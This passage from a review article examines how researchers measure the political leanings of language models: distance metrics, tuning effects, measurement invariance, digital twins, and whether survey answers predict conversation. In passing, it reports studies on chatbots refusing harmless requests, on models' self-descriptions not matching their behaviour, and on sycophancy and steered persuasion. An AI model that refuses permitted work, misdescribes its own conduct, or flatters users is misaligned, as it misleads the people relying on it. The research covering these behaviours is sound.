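| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All "strongly agree" | All "agree" | 0.25 | 1 |
| All "strongly agree" | All "strongly disagree" | 1 | 1 |
| 50% yes | 60% yes | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 90% yes | 100% yes | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The first two rows assume a five-point scale. Jensen–Shannon gives the same score to a near miss and a complete reversal, so it suits questions whose options have no order. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses it for those questions and Wasserstein for ordered scales. The last two rows both have a 10-point gap, but Jensen–Shannon puts the model much further from the public when it never gives an answer that some of the public give. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the two distances with equal weight, but the single score makes it harder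 to see what kind of mismatch produced it.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses both the Wasserstein distance and the total variation distance. When there are only two options, as in the court cases, both equal the gap between the two support rates. For the three invented cases, both would be 0.40.

None of these distances shows whether a model is to the left or right of the public. A model that is 10 points to the left of the public on every question has the same average distance as one that is 10 points to the left on half the questions and 10 points to the right on the rest. The distances also don't measure how answers to different questions are related, which *Beyond Marginal Distributions* examines.

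The distances are also harder to interpret when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. In an example from *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a model answered a question about religion as a middle-aged American man. Real answers were spread across the scale, with 37% of men choosing 10, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5. A moderate distance could come from answers concentrated near the middle like this, or from answers that vary as much as people's but are shifted to one side.

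### Training text or instruction tuning

Xu and colleagues attribute models' political leanings to pretraining data. Aldahoul and colleagues found instead that base models were mostly near the political centre and moved left with instruction tuning. Other studies support each view.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) extended the work on training text to three families of open models, Pythia, Falcon and OLMo 3. Every collection of text had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, with 1.7 to 2.6 times as many in the text for initial training and 4.5 to 6.3 times as many in the smaller collections for tuning. The researchers gave the models 239 policy statements, each in 72 versions. The models' positions on eight broad issues had an average correlation of 0.88 with the positions in the training text. For OLMo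 3, the correlation was about 0.91 in the base model and 0.96 after the first stage of tuning.

These correlations look much stronger than the ones for court cases, but they are based on only eight issues. Some are left-wing causes, such as environmental protection, and others are right-wing ones, such as restricting migration. Any two sources that lean left will support the first kind and oppose the second, so they will correlate strongly even if they have nothing else in common.

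Several studies of tuning suggest the opposite. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven pairs of base and tuned models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China, while the tuned version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a preference that forced-choice questions don't reveal.

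The most direct evidence comes from *Value Drifts*, in which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned the same base models on different sets of examples. Tuning a small Llama 3 model on real conversations with ChatGPT made its answers on immigration much more neutral, while tuning it on synthetic instructions instead made them more supportive of immigration. Tuning data can therefore change a model's stance, but the experiment did not vary the text the models had first learned from.

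Xu and colleagues measured which cases a model supports more than others, while Aldahoul and colleagues measured how far left its answers are on average. Both findings could be true if the training text determines the pattern across cases and tuning determines the overall level. For example, suppose a base model takes the liberal side in three cases at rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and tuning raises them to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The average moves 20 percentage points to the left, but the correlation with the training text does not change.

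The court study also could not detect an effect of tuning, because all eight models had already been tuned and there was no base model for comparison. The researchers found no link between OLMo's answers and its tuning data, but they had relevant documents for only 15 cases from one set and 10 from the other. With so few cases, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 in the first set or 0.63 in the second to be significant.

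A third view is that the lean comes partly from how the questions are asked. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a tuned model gave balanced answers to all 84 political prompts, even though its internal workings still separated the two parties' positions. It suggests that earlier studies found a left-wing lean because they forced models to choose a side.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment whose design could help to settle the dispute. They tuned two base models on each of two datasets, repeating the tuning with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance. They tested 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, and found that models with the same base were more alike than models with the same tuning data. The same may not hold for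 politics. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found more mixed results for arbitrary choices such as naming a butterfly. Preferences that survived a change of scenario mostly came from initial training, while those that depended on the wording grew with tuning.

A political version would put the 32 court cases to all four models. Suppose these were the shares of liberal answers:

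| | Left-leaning tuning data | Balanced tuning data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model from left-leaning text | 70% | 50% |
| Base model from balanced text | 65% | 45% |

In this invented result, changing the tuning data moves the share by 20 points and changing the text moves it by 5, so tuning would explain most of the overall lean. The researchers would also need to check which models had the same pattern of answers across cases, since the pattern could depend on the text even if the average did not.

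The hard part would be finding the two base models. Ceron and colleagues found that the pretraining datasets had nearly the same political positions, with an average correlation of 0.96. Someone would probably have to build a dataset with a different political lean and train a model on it from scratch, which is far more expensive than tuning an existing one.

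## Whether questionnaires measure the same thing in models and people

Any comparison between a model and the public, whether by correlation, distance or position on a scale, assumes that a question measures the same thing in both. Few researchers have tested this, and those who have mostly used questionnaires about personality, work or general values. Some had a model answer as many different people and checked whether its answers to different questions were related in the same way as real people's answers. Others treated each model as a single respondent and looked at how the models differed. Placing models on a left-right scale only makes sense if differences between models mean the same thing as differences between people.

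### How matching averages can hide a different structure

Sühr and colleagues use personality tests to show that matching people's average scores is weak evidence that a model answers as people do. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores tend to fall near the middle (2.89 to 3.66 across five traits in one sample). The tests reverse some statements, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both count towards extraversion. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is close to people's averages.

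Averages can match even when a model does respond to the questions. Suppose a survey has two questions about economic policy and two about social issues such as abortion. A model simulates a sample of voters, and the average answer to every question is the same as in the real sample. The correlations, however, differ:

| | Real voters | Simulated voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between two questions on the same subject | 0.60 | 0.70 |
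| Correlation between questions on different subjects | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Different subjects divided by same subject | 0.33 | 0.93 |

The ratio in the last row estimates how strongly people's economic and social views are correlated, after allowing for the noise in single answers. Economic views only weakly predict social views among real voters, but predict them very strongly among simulated voters. If views follow a bell curve and half of each sample is on the right on each subject, about 39% of real voters are on the right on one subject and on the left on the other, compared with 12% of simulated voters.

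The simulated sample is missing most of the libertarians and most of the people who are economically left-wing and socially conservative. A researcher who compared the simulated and human samples question by question would see no difference. A scale fitted to the simulated answers would also treat a question about abortion as nearly as good a guide to someone's economic views as a question about taxes.

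### Simulated employees in Lithuania

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran this kind of check on a 2020 survey of 263 employees in Lithuania. The employees answered 68 questions about their performance and engagement at work and their attitudes to change in their organisation. The questions form four questionnaires with three subscales each. Thirty-seven models then answered as 100 of these employees, using 11 facts about each person, such as age, education and whether they were a manager.

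Psychologists call the ratio in the table above the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, and often treat two subscales as indistinguishable if it exceeds 0.85. Of the 12 pairs of subscales within the four questionnaires, the real employees' answers failed to separate four, and the models' answers failed to separate 67% on average. Only one model, Qwen 3.5 397B, did as well as the real employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model may turn a detailed profile into one general character, such as a conscientious worker, and answer every question as that character would.

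They also tested whether each question was tied to the same underlying trait in models as in people. *Tucker's φ* compares two sets of loadings, *a* for people and *b* for the model:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² Σb²)

A φ of 1 means that the loadings have the same pattern, but φ can be high even when the patterns differ considerably. If three questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in people and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in a model, φ is still 0.86, although the question with the highest loading in people has the lowest in the model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the questions 500 times for each model to estimate what φ would be by chance.

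| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest φ, but the evidence that models preserve the structure is stronger for work performance. The other seven models had no usable solution for work performance, so none of them clearly failed. Beating chance is still a weak test, because it does not require equal loadings.

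The excess correlation can lead to false findings. Psychologists often test whether one thing affects another through a third, for example whether attitudes to change affect performance through engagement. Seven such paths did not exist among the real employees, but the simulated employees showed significant effects on four of them, as one would expect if nearly all the variables in the simulated data are correlated.

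Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined several measures into a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The 100 employees' real answers scored 0.89 against the full sample, and the best model scored 0.81. A statistical program with no language model, which imitated the averages and correlations in the other 163 employees' answers, scored 0.82. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which had no one's answers to imitate. But a researcher who already has real answers from 163 people would gain little from adding a model.

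The researchers also attempted a standard test of measurement invariance, but left it out of the scoring because the calculations often failed to converge with so few respondents. The other results are strong evidence against invariance, but not a formal test of it.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a model that receives a particular person's earlier survey answers and then answers new questions as that person. Zhang and Ma (2026) completed a formal test of whether a Big Five personality questionnaire measures the same thing in people and their twins, using four models, in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. Their method draws each question as a point in a network and links questions that respondents tend to answer alike. It then tests for configural invariance, which here means that the same questions cluster together in people and twins. It also tests for metric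 invariance, which means that the questions have equal loadings, or equally strong links to their clusters, in both groups.

Google's Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected clusters regardless of how much information it had about each person, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in only one condition. But no comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance in this dataset. Loadings differed significantly between people and twins for more than half of the questions, and the twins' loadings were often stronger. In another dataset, the real people's answers did not form five clean clusters either. Human data also fell short in the grouping test by Khan and colleagues, so a failed test does not always mean the model is at fault.

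The twins did much better on simpler measures. Across 17 tasks from psychology and decision research, the models' accuracy was between 68% and 72%, but the correlations between twins' and people's answers to the same question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. A twin that gave the typical answer to every question would be fairly accurate, because most people are fairly typical, but it would not show how individuals differ. When Zhang and Ma then adjusted the twins' average answer to each question to match people's, the gaps in average trait scores nearly disappeared, but the correlations for individual questions barely changed.

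### Political choices in three countries

A more basic problem with political choices is that a question can divide left from right differently in models than in people. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) used choices between pairs of policy proposals by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. Open-weight models simulated these people choosing between the same pairs, using prompts that included each person's own left-right position as a number.

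For each proposal, the researchers measured the difference between left-wing and right-wing responses, first among real people and then among simulated ones. In Chile, the correlation between the two sets of differences was −0.44 for Qwen3 32B, so proposals that appealed to the real right tended to appeal to the simulated left. When the researchers labelled the ends of the scale in the prompt "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to 0.41 in Chile, from 0.49 to 0.83 in France, and from 0.41 to 0.77 in Brazil. The labels therefore changed how closely the model matched people on which proposals appeal to the left and which to the right. The researchers tried the labels on only one model, after seeing its earlier results, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

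Clearer labels did not make the simulated people as varied as real ones. In the main comparisons, the variance of their estimated positions was 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance for real people. The models also predicted individuals' choices less accurately than a rule based only on how popular each proposal was. On the same set of Chilean choices, the models were right 53% to 61% of the time and the rule 68%.

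### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) studied how models differ when each answers as itself. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people. Most covered personality, emotions, well-being and mental health, but some measured right-wing authoritarianism, support for social hierarchy and moral values. Each prompt contained one statement and instructions to answer with a number.

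The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and applied principal component analysis to the 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance between models, compared with about 8% for the largest component in random data of this size. The questionnaires supposedly measure things as different as mindfulness, anxiety and the need for certainty, but the first component is as large as it would be if every pair of questionnaires had a correlation of about 0.46, ignoring its direction.

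Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" and interpret it partly as a model's readiness to describe itself as having inner experiences. Statements about bodily reactions and emotional distress tended to be associated with high scores. The researchers also told the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe trembling or grief without claiming either for itself. They then calculated a score from the statements on which this instruction reduced disagreement between models. This score correlated with the component at 0.86.

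Three psychology interns who had not seen the models' answers rated about 300 statements on six properties. Statements about inner life tended to score high on the component, and socially desirable statements tended to score low. The link with desirability was stronger (−0.41, compared with 0.23 for inner life, on a standardised scale). Together, the six properties explained only 22% of the variation between statements, so "willingness to claim feelings" partly describes the component.

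Models from the same company can score differently on the scale. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score of all 50 models, at −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5.

People differ in how anxious they are, but hardly anyone denies being anxious by saying they have no body or feelings. A questionnaire that separates models mainly by what they will claim about themselves therefore ranks them in an order with no clear human equivalent. This can affect political scores. Suppose a questionnaire has eight statements about policy and four about feelings, such as "I feel angry when people burn the flag", and agreement is the conservative answer to all 12. Two models each agree with four of the policy statements. One rejects all four statements about feelings, saying it has none, and the other agrees with all four. They give conservative answers to 33%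 and 67% of the statements, although their views on policy are equally conservative.

Bills, court cases and most survey questions about policy are not about feelings, so this part of the problem should affect them less. Social desirability could still matter. A model may reject a statement that supports social hierarchy because it avoids anything that sounds unpleasant, and this would make it look left-wing.

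The study has weaknesses as evidence about measurement invariance. No human sample answered the same 45 questionnaires, so the models' component cannot be compared with a human one. The researchers also weighted each questionnaire's statements by how the models' answers varied together, instead of using the official scoring keys. This may have made a habit common to many questionnaires more prominent. Missing answers reduced the data too, and only 31 of the 50 models gave a usable answer to every statement on the authoritarianism scale.

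### A map of ten values

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed 106 models in the same space as about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The space has ten dimensions, one for each basic value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. They include power, security, tradition and benevolence (care for people close to oneself).

The survey was not designed to measure these ten values, so five language models marked which values each of 242 questions reflects, and a majority vote decided which links to keep. The researchers then converted each answer to a number between 0 and 1. For a question about how important something is, "very important" counts as 1, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0. A person's score on a value is the average over all the questions linked to it. The models answered each question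 against 625 backgrounds that differed in factors such as economic pressure and social rank, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model.

Models clustered in a small region at the edge of the human range. Closed-source models were on average 0.98 from the human average and open-source models 0.75, compared with a human baseline of 0.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest away, at 1.51. Most of the leading models were closest to a group that makes up about 10% of survey respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Some models were not unusual, such as Hunyuan 7B, a small Chinese model whose distance from the average was 0.41, below the human baseline.

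These distances depend on the links between questions and values, and an example from the paper casts doubt on those links. All five models linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation (excitement and novelty) and conformity (restraint), which Schwartz's theory places on opposing sides. Benevolence is the obvious choice. The models' agreement does not show that the links are right, and at least four of the five were also among the models that the study measured.

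The distances could also reflect how emphatically someone answers. If two respondents had the same priorities but one said "very important" wherever the other said "rather important", their scores on questions scored this way would differ by 0.34 on each of the ten values. They would then be 0.34 × √10, or about 1.08, apart, which is more than the average closed-source model's distance from people. Researchers who use Schwartz's own questionnaires often subtract each person's average rating to avoid this problem, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe doing this. One of their five human groups scores low on all ten values, as we would expect if its members avoided strong answers.

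The spread of the models' answers is also hard to compare with the spread of people's answers. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the population of any country in the survey. But a model's spread comes from one respondent in different situations, while a country's comes from different respondents, each in their own situation.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their framework predicts how a model's values can be changed. The framework predicted the least intensive method that would work, with methods ranging from a new prompt to continuing the model's initial training on selected text. On new data, it was right in 14 of 20 cases. However, a new prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so always predicting a prompt would have been more accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a survey question reflects the same value in models as in people, but they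 acknowledge that instruments designed for human thinking may miss features of models' values.

### Whether to drop human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI systems. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead. They argue that designers choose a psychological test's questions and scoring based on how a particular population answers, so a score loses its meaning outside that population until someone validates the test again.

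They also argue that the usual studies could hardly have found that a model has no personality. If a model's average personality score is close to people's, researchers call the model human-like, and if the score is far from people's, they say the model has a different personality.

They propose developing tests specifically for AI instead, though they concede that the field has to solve several open problems first. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) took a step in this direction in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, calibrating 105 political items on six models, some of which they had tuned to be left-wing or right-wing. Because the calibration included no human respondents, the scale can show which of two models is further left, but it cannot place a model among voters.

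Other researchers accept giving human questionnaires to models but draw narrower conclusions from them. Plisiecki and colleagues recommend using the scores to describe how models respond under the conditions studied, and Zhang and Ma consider digital twins useful for constructs and tasks where human data support them. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models with people on human tests can give valuable insights into what models can do.

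The disagreement is therefore about what a given claim assumes. "The model gave the same answer as most Democrats on 38 of 46 questions" describes only its answers and needs no theory of ideology, whereas "The model is to the left of the average Democrat" requires measurement invariance. Researchers often collect evidence for the first kind of claim and then report the second. Claims about what a model will do outside the questionnaire need separate evidence. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that tests of sexism, racism and morality gave unreliable scores when the answer options appeared in reverse order, and that the scores were poor predictors of the models' behaviour.

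### What a passing test would look like

A direct test compares how models and people answer one question when they have the same position on the others. Here are invented results for three questions, with the percentages who give the conservative answer among respondents on the left, in the centre and on the right:

| Question | People | Models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut taxes on business | 20, 50, 80 | 22, 48, 79 | Works alike |
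| Spend more on the police | 30, 50, 70 | 50, 70, 85 | Same discrimination, different cutpoint |
| "I feel proud when I see the flag" | 20, 50, 80 | 5, 5, 5 | Does not separate models |

The police question would make every model look more conservative than a person with the same views, and the flag question would make most models look more liberal. A questionnaire can place models and people on one scale if nearly all of its questions resemble the one about business taxes, or if enough of them do to link the two groups without relying on the rest.

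*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to models. It compares human and model ratings of online comments for hate speech, and estimates for each question whether a model is harsher or more lenient than its overall severity would predict. The largest disagreements suggested that models read the questions about severe content more literally than people do, but applied the general label "hate speech" more broadly. The same calculation would work for opinions.

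A convincing test also needs enough respondents. With 50 models, the share that answers yes to a question has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points when the true share is half. A test could easily miss a 10-point difference between models and people, and researchers might then conclude that the question works the same way in both groups. They would need nearly 400 independent models to reduce the margin to five points, and many models are closely related. Asking one model to play hundreds of people gives a larger sample, but it tests the simulated people, not the differences between models. Researchers should decide in advance the largest difference they will accept, and pass the question only if the data rule out anything larger.

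The result should hold when the prompt changes, since two labels altered the Chilean results. It would also help to include respondents with known habits, such as a program that always picks the first option. If the questionnaire passes the test for them too, the test is too weak.

No political or legal instrument appears to have passed a test like this, and nobody seems to have tested most of them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues connect their findings on translation to measurement invariance but say they did not run a full test of it. Aldahoul and colleagues assume invariance when they scale models jointly with legislators and justices. The choices in Chile, France and Brazil come closest to a political test. There, the models never matched people's choices, the variety of those choices and people's political divisions all in the same condition.

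The survey by Jessee, Malhotra and Sen already provides thousands of people's answers about Supreme Court cases. But those cases are famous, so models may remember the rulings. Using undecided cases would avoid this problem, if pollsters asked the public about them before the Court ruled.

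## Whether survey positions predict what models say in conversation

In psychology, a test has *predictive validity* if its scores predict something outside the test, as when exam results predict job performance. A model's position on a political scale comes from forced choices, but most people who discuss politics with a chatbot don't force it to choose. If the position describes the model in general, a model that scores further left should also give more left-leaning answers to ordinary questions.

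Models' answers can change even when the task differs only slightly from the questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice website, with those of 184 elected members of the National Council. The further left a party was, the more the models agreed with it. But when Barmettler asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 real federal referendums, they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, about as often on progressive ones as on conservative ones.

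Some of this shift may have little to do with politics. Swiss voters reject most popular initiatives, so a model that usually votes no, or that has memorized the results, will tend to agree with the parties on the winning side. Still, positions differed between the two sets of questions even though both offered fixed options.

### Real questions answered by newer models

Aldahoul and colleagues drew political questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A classifier model labelled 1,493 of 42,300 conversations with users in the United States as political, and the researchers kept the 1,019 that had at most three turns. They then asked five newer models the user's first substantive political question from each conversation, without fixed answer options.

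Three other models, acting as judges, read each question with all six answers, shuffled and without names, and labelled each answer conservative, liberal or neutral. All three judges gave valid labels for 883 conversations, and the majority label counted. The net liberal lean is the percentage of liberal answers minus the percentage of conservative ones.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
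| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

All of the models leaned liberal on balance in conversation, as they do on surveys. But a lean shared by all models would produce this result even if survey positions didn't predict how individual models differ. If survey positions are predictive, models that score further left on the survey should also lean further left in conversation.

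The replay offers little evidence that survey positions predict what models say in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are the only replayed models that clearly also appear in the study's survey scores by topic. On the scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican, Claude's eight topic scores for 2022 average 0.34 and DeepSeek's average −0.09. Claude is therefore well to the right of DeepSeek on the survey, but it leaned slightly further left in conversation, by a margin small enough to be chance. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the agreement between surveys and conversations as "directional rather than issue-by-issue".

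The replay is a much better guide to how models differ in conversation, because every model answered the same questions. In the original conversations, GPT-4's answers had a net lean of +2.1 and GPT-3.5's had +8.6, but users had asked the two models different things.

### What model judges add and distort

Paying people to read 5,298 answers three times each would be difficult, and model judges can assess free text without forcing it into "support" or "oppose". But the judges agreed only modestly, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.38, and all three gave the same label between 52% and 64% of the time. Random disagreement of this kind would mostly obscure differences between models, so the 17-point gap between Mistral Large 3 and the original answers is probably real.

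Errors that the judges share are harder to detect. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) asked three judge models to score a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. The judges agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91), so measuring their agreement would not have revealed that they scored the balanced answer as left-leaning. The replay had no such control answers, so its zero point may be off too, and some of the models' liberal lean may come from the judges.

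The choice of judges also created a possible conflict of interest. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral. Anthropic and Mistral each made one of the five newer models, and OpenAI made the original ones, although Aldahoul and colleagues write that the judges came from laboratories not represented among the models being judged. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Mistral's model came out as the least neutral.

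How well judges match people depends on the task. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), judges decided whether a chatbot's reply challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified a user's argument. They scored 87.4 out of 100 against human labels, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Rating how far an answer leans left or right is harder. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average ratings of three judges had a correlation of 0.63 with those of three people over 100 answers, which the researchers deliberately chose from the condition in which the judges agreed least.

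Human raters can check which way a model leans. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had 7,434 people give 208,152 ratings of models' answers to 200 prompts from Reddit users. For every model except Grok, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

### Grok's answers on both sides

Grok's net lean in the replay was less than a point from that of the original answers, but its mix of answers was very different. It gave conservative answers more often than any other model, and it gave liberal answers more often and neutral answers far less often than the original models. Net lean subtracts one side from the other, so a model that stays neutral can have the same net lean as one that takes each side equally often.

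Grok leaned conservative on war and the military (−5.7 points) and on surveillance and privacy (−12.5), and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. Aldahoul and colleagues describe this as a libertarian-populist profile. However, about a third of Grok's conservative answers came from 66 prompts about alternate histories of Nazi Germany, where the judges labelled 59.4% of its answers conservative. Without those answers, its net lean would be between +9 and +12, close to DeepSeek's. A conservative label on a story about a Nazi victory is also very weak evidence of whether the model would support tax cuts.

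### Whether measured positions move people

Aldahoul and colleagues next ran a preregistered experiment in which 1,523 Americans each considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before saying whether they supported a proposal, most participants discussed it for three minutes with a model. The researchers had picked the models whose measured positions on that topic were the most conservative or most liberal. They told some models to argue their side and the others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

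The table shows how each kind of conversation changed the odds that a participant took the conservative side. The comparison group either had no conversation or talked to a model that presented both sides.

| Model in the conversation | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative position, unsteered | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Liberal position, unsteered | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.19 |
| Told to argue the conservative side | 2.16 | 1.74 to 2.67 |
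| Told to argue the liberal side | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

The main test compared the conservative and liberal unsteered models and gave an odds ratio of 0.98, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.17, where 1 means no effect. If half of the people who talked to the liberal models took the conservative side, a ratio of 1.17 would mean that 54% of those who talked to the conservative models did. So the true gap could be as large as about four points, or two points of movement in each direction. The interval rules out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, a ratio of about 1.56, or 61% against 50%. It does not rule out an effect as large as a typical campaign advert's. Adverts moved votes by 0.7 to 2.3 points in the studies they cite.

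The null result could mean that the models did not express their measured positions in conversation, or that they expressed them without persuading anyone. The evidence favours the first explanation. Unsteered conversations ended on the model's measured side 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance if every conversation ended on one side or the other. Steered models also shifted opinions by more than 10 percentage points relative to unsteered ones, so three minutes was long enough to persuade people. A Carnegie Endowment review (2026) describes a similar pattern in a test of 19 models on over 700 political issues, where prompting and further training made models significantly more persuasive.

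The experiment cannot show that measured positions never predict what models say in conversation, because some of the positions were doubtful. When researchers pick the models with the most extreme of about 40 noisy scores, those scores tend to be extreme partly by chance. GLM 5 Turbo represented the conservative side on immigration, although it had answered only 19% of the survey questions when the researchers reworded the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro represented the liberal side on guns, although it had scored close to the median voter on the 2022 survey.

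Researchers could run a stronger test by rating what each model said in each unsteered conversation, then checking whether survey positions predict those ratings and whether the ratings predict participants' votes. If the ratings predict votes but survey positions don't predict the ratings, a survey position would matter little to people who chat with a model, but it could still matter to software that makes the model choose between fixed options.

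### Self-reports and behaviour in 25 models

Survey answers may predict conversation poorly because the questionnaires were designed for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with a questionnaire about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each of 300 items 30 times. Their answers formed five traits, and the scores were highly consistent within the questionnaire and between repeated runs.

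Each model then replied five times to each of 20 ordinary prompts. Some prompts gave it a chance to be, for example, cautious or long-winded. For the five traits, 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 replies, and three judge models rated all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
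| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed on how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched these ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Because the human ratings are noisy, even a perfect self-report could reach correlations of only 0.55 to 0.78 with them. Only verbosity came near its limit, and even those self-reports barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

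The result for responsiveness is a reason for caution about the replay. Self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings but almost none with the ratings of people who read the same replies. Contreras avoided one possible source of bias by not letting any judge rate models from its own company.

With 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is uncertain, and the average is more reliable. The gap may also come from the question format. When Contreras tested the same tendencies by having models choose between four actions in a scenario, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the rating scales (−0.07). The findings apply to political surveys only by analogy, because none of the traits is political and supporting a policy is not a description of one's own behaviour. But they show that writing new questions for AI, as Sühr and colleagues recommend, is not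 enough by itself to make a questionnaire predictive.

### Roleplay and simulated users

PoliticsBench replaces the questionnaire with 20 stories about subjects such as a union drive at work or a city's decision to protect undocumented immigrants. Each story has four stages that put growing pressure on the model to take a stance. The model first says how it feels about the conflict, and later says what is non-negotiable and what it had to sacrifice. Judges score each reply on five liberal traits, such as egalitarianism, and five conservative ones, such as deference to authority.

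Seven of the eight models had average scores between +25 and +39. Grok averaged −7.8, which does not differ significantly from zero, although Khetan and Khetan also give its score as −22.7 without explaining the difference. Its scores varied far more between stories than most models' did, with a standard deviation of 30.8, so its average again combines answers on both sides. The balanced answer scored +15.5, so scores should be compared with that rather than with zero. By that comparison, Grok is clearly on the right, and Claude, at +24.8, is only modestly on the left.

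Models committed to positions more strongly in the roleplay than when asked directly, with average commitment rising from 3.1 to 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. This is to be expected, because the story demands a decision and is in effect a forced choice spread over several turns. The scores varied more between paraphrases in the later stages. No people have played the same stories under the same judges, so a score of +25 can't yet be compared with a human score. Researchers could allow that comparison by having voters or politicians write replies.

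*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests models in conditions closer to ordinary use. A second model plays a user with a given persona and discusses a topic for five turns, adapting to each reply. A judge then classifies the tested model's final answer. The tested model gets no list of options and no sign that it is being tested, but the conversations depend on who the user seems to be.

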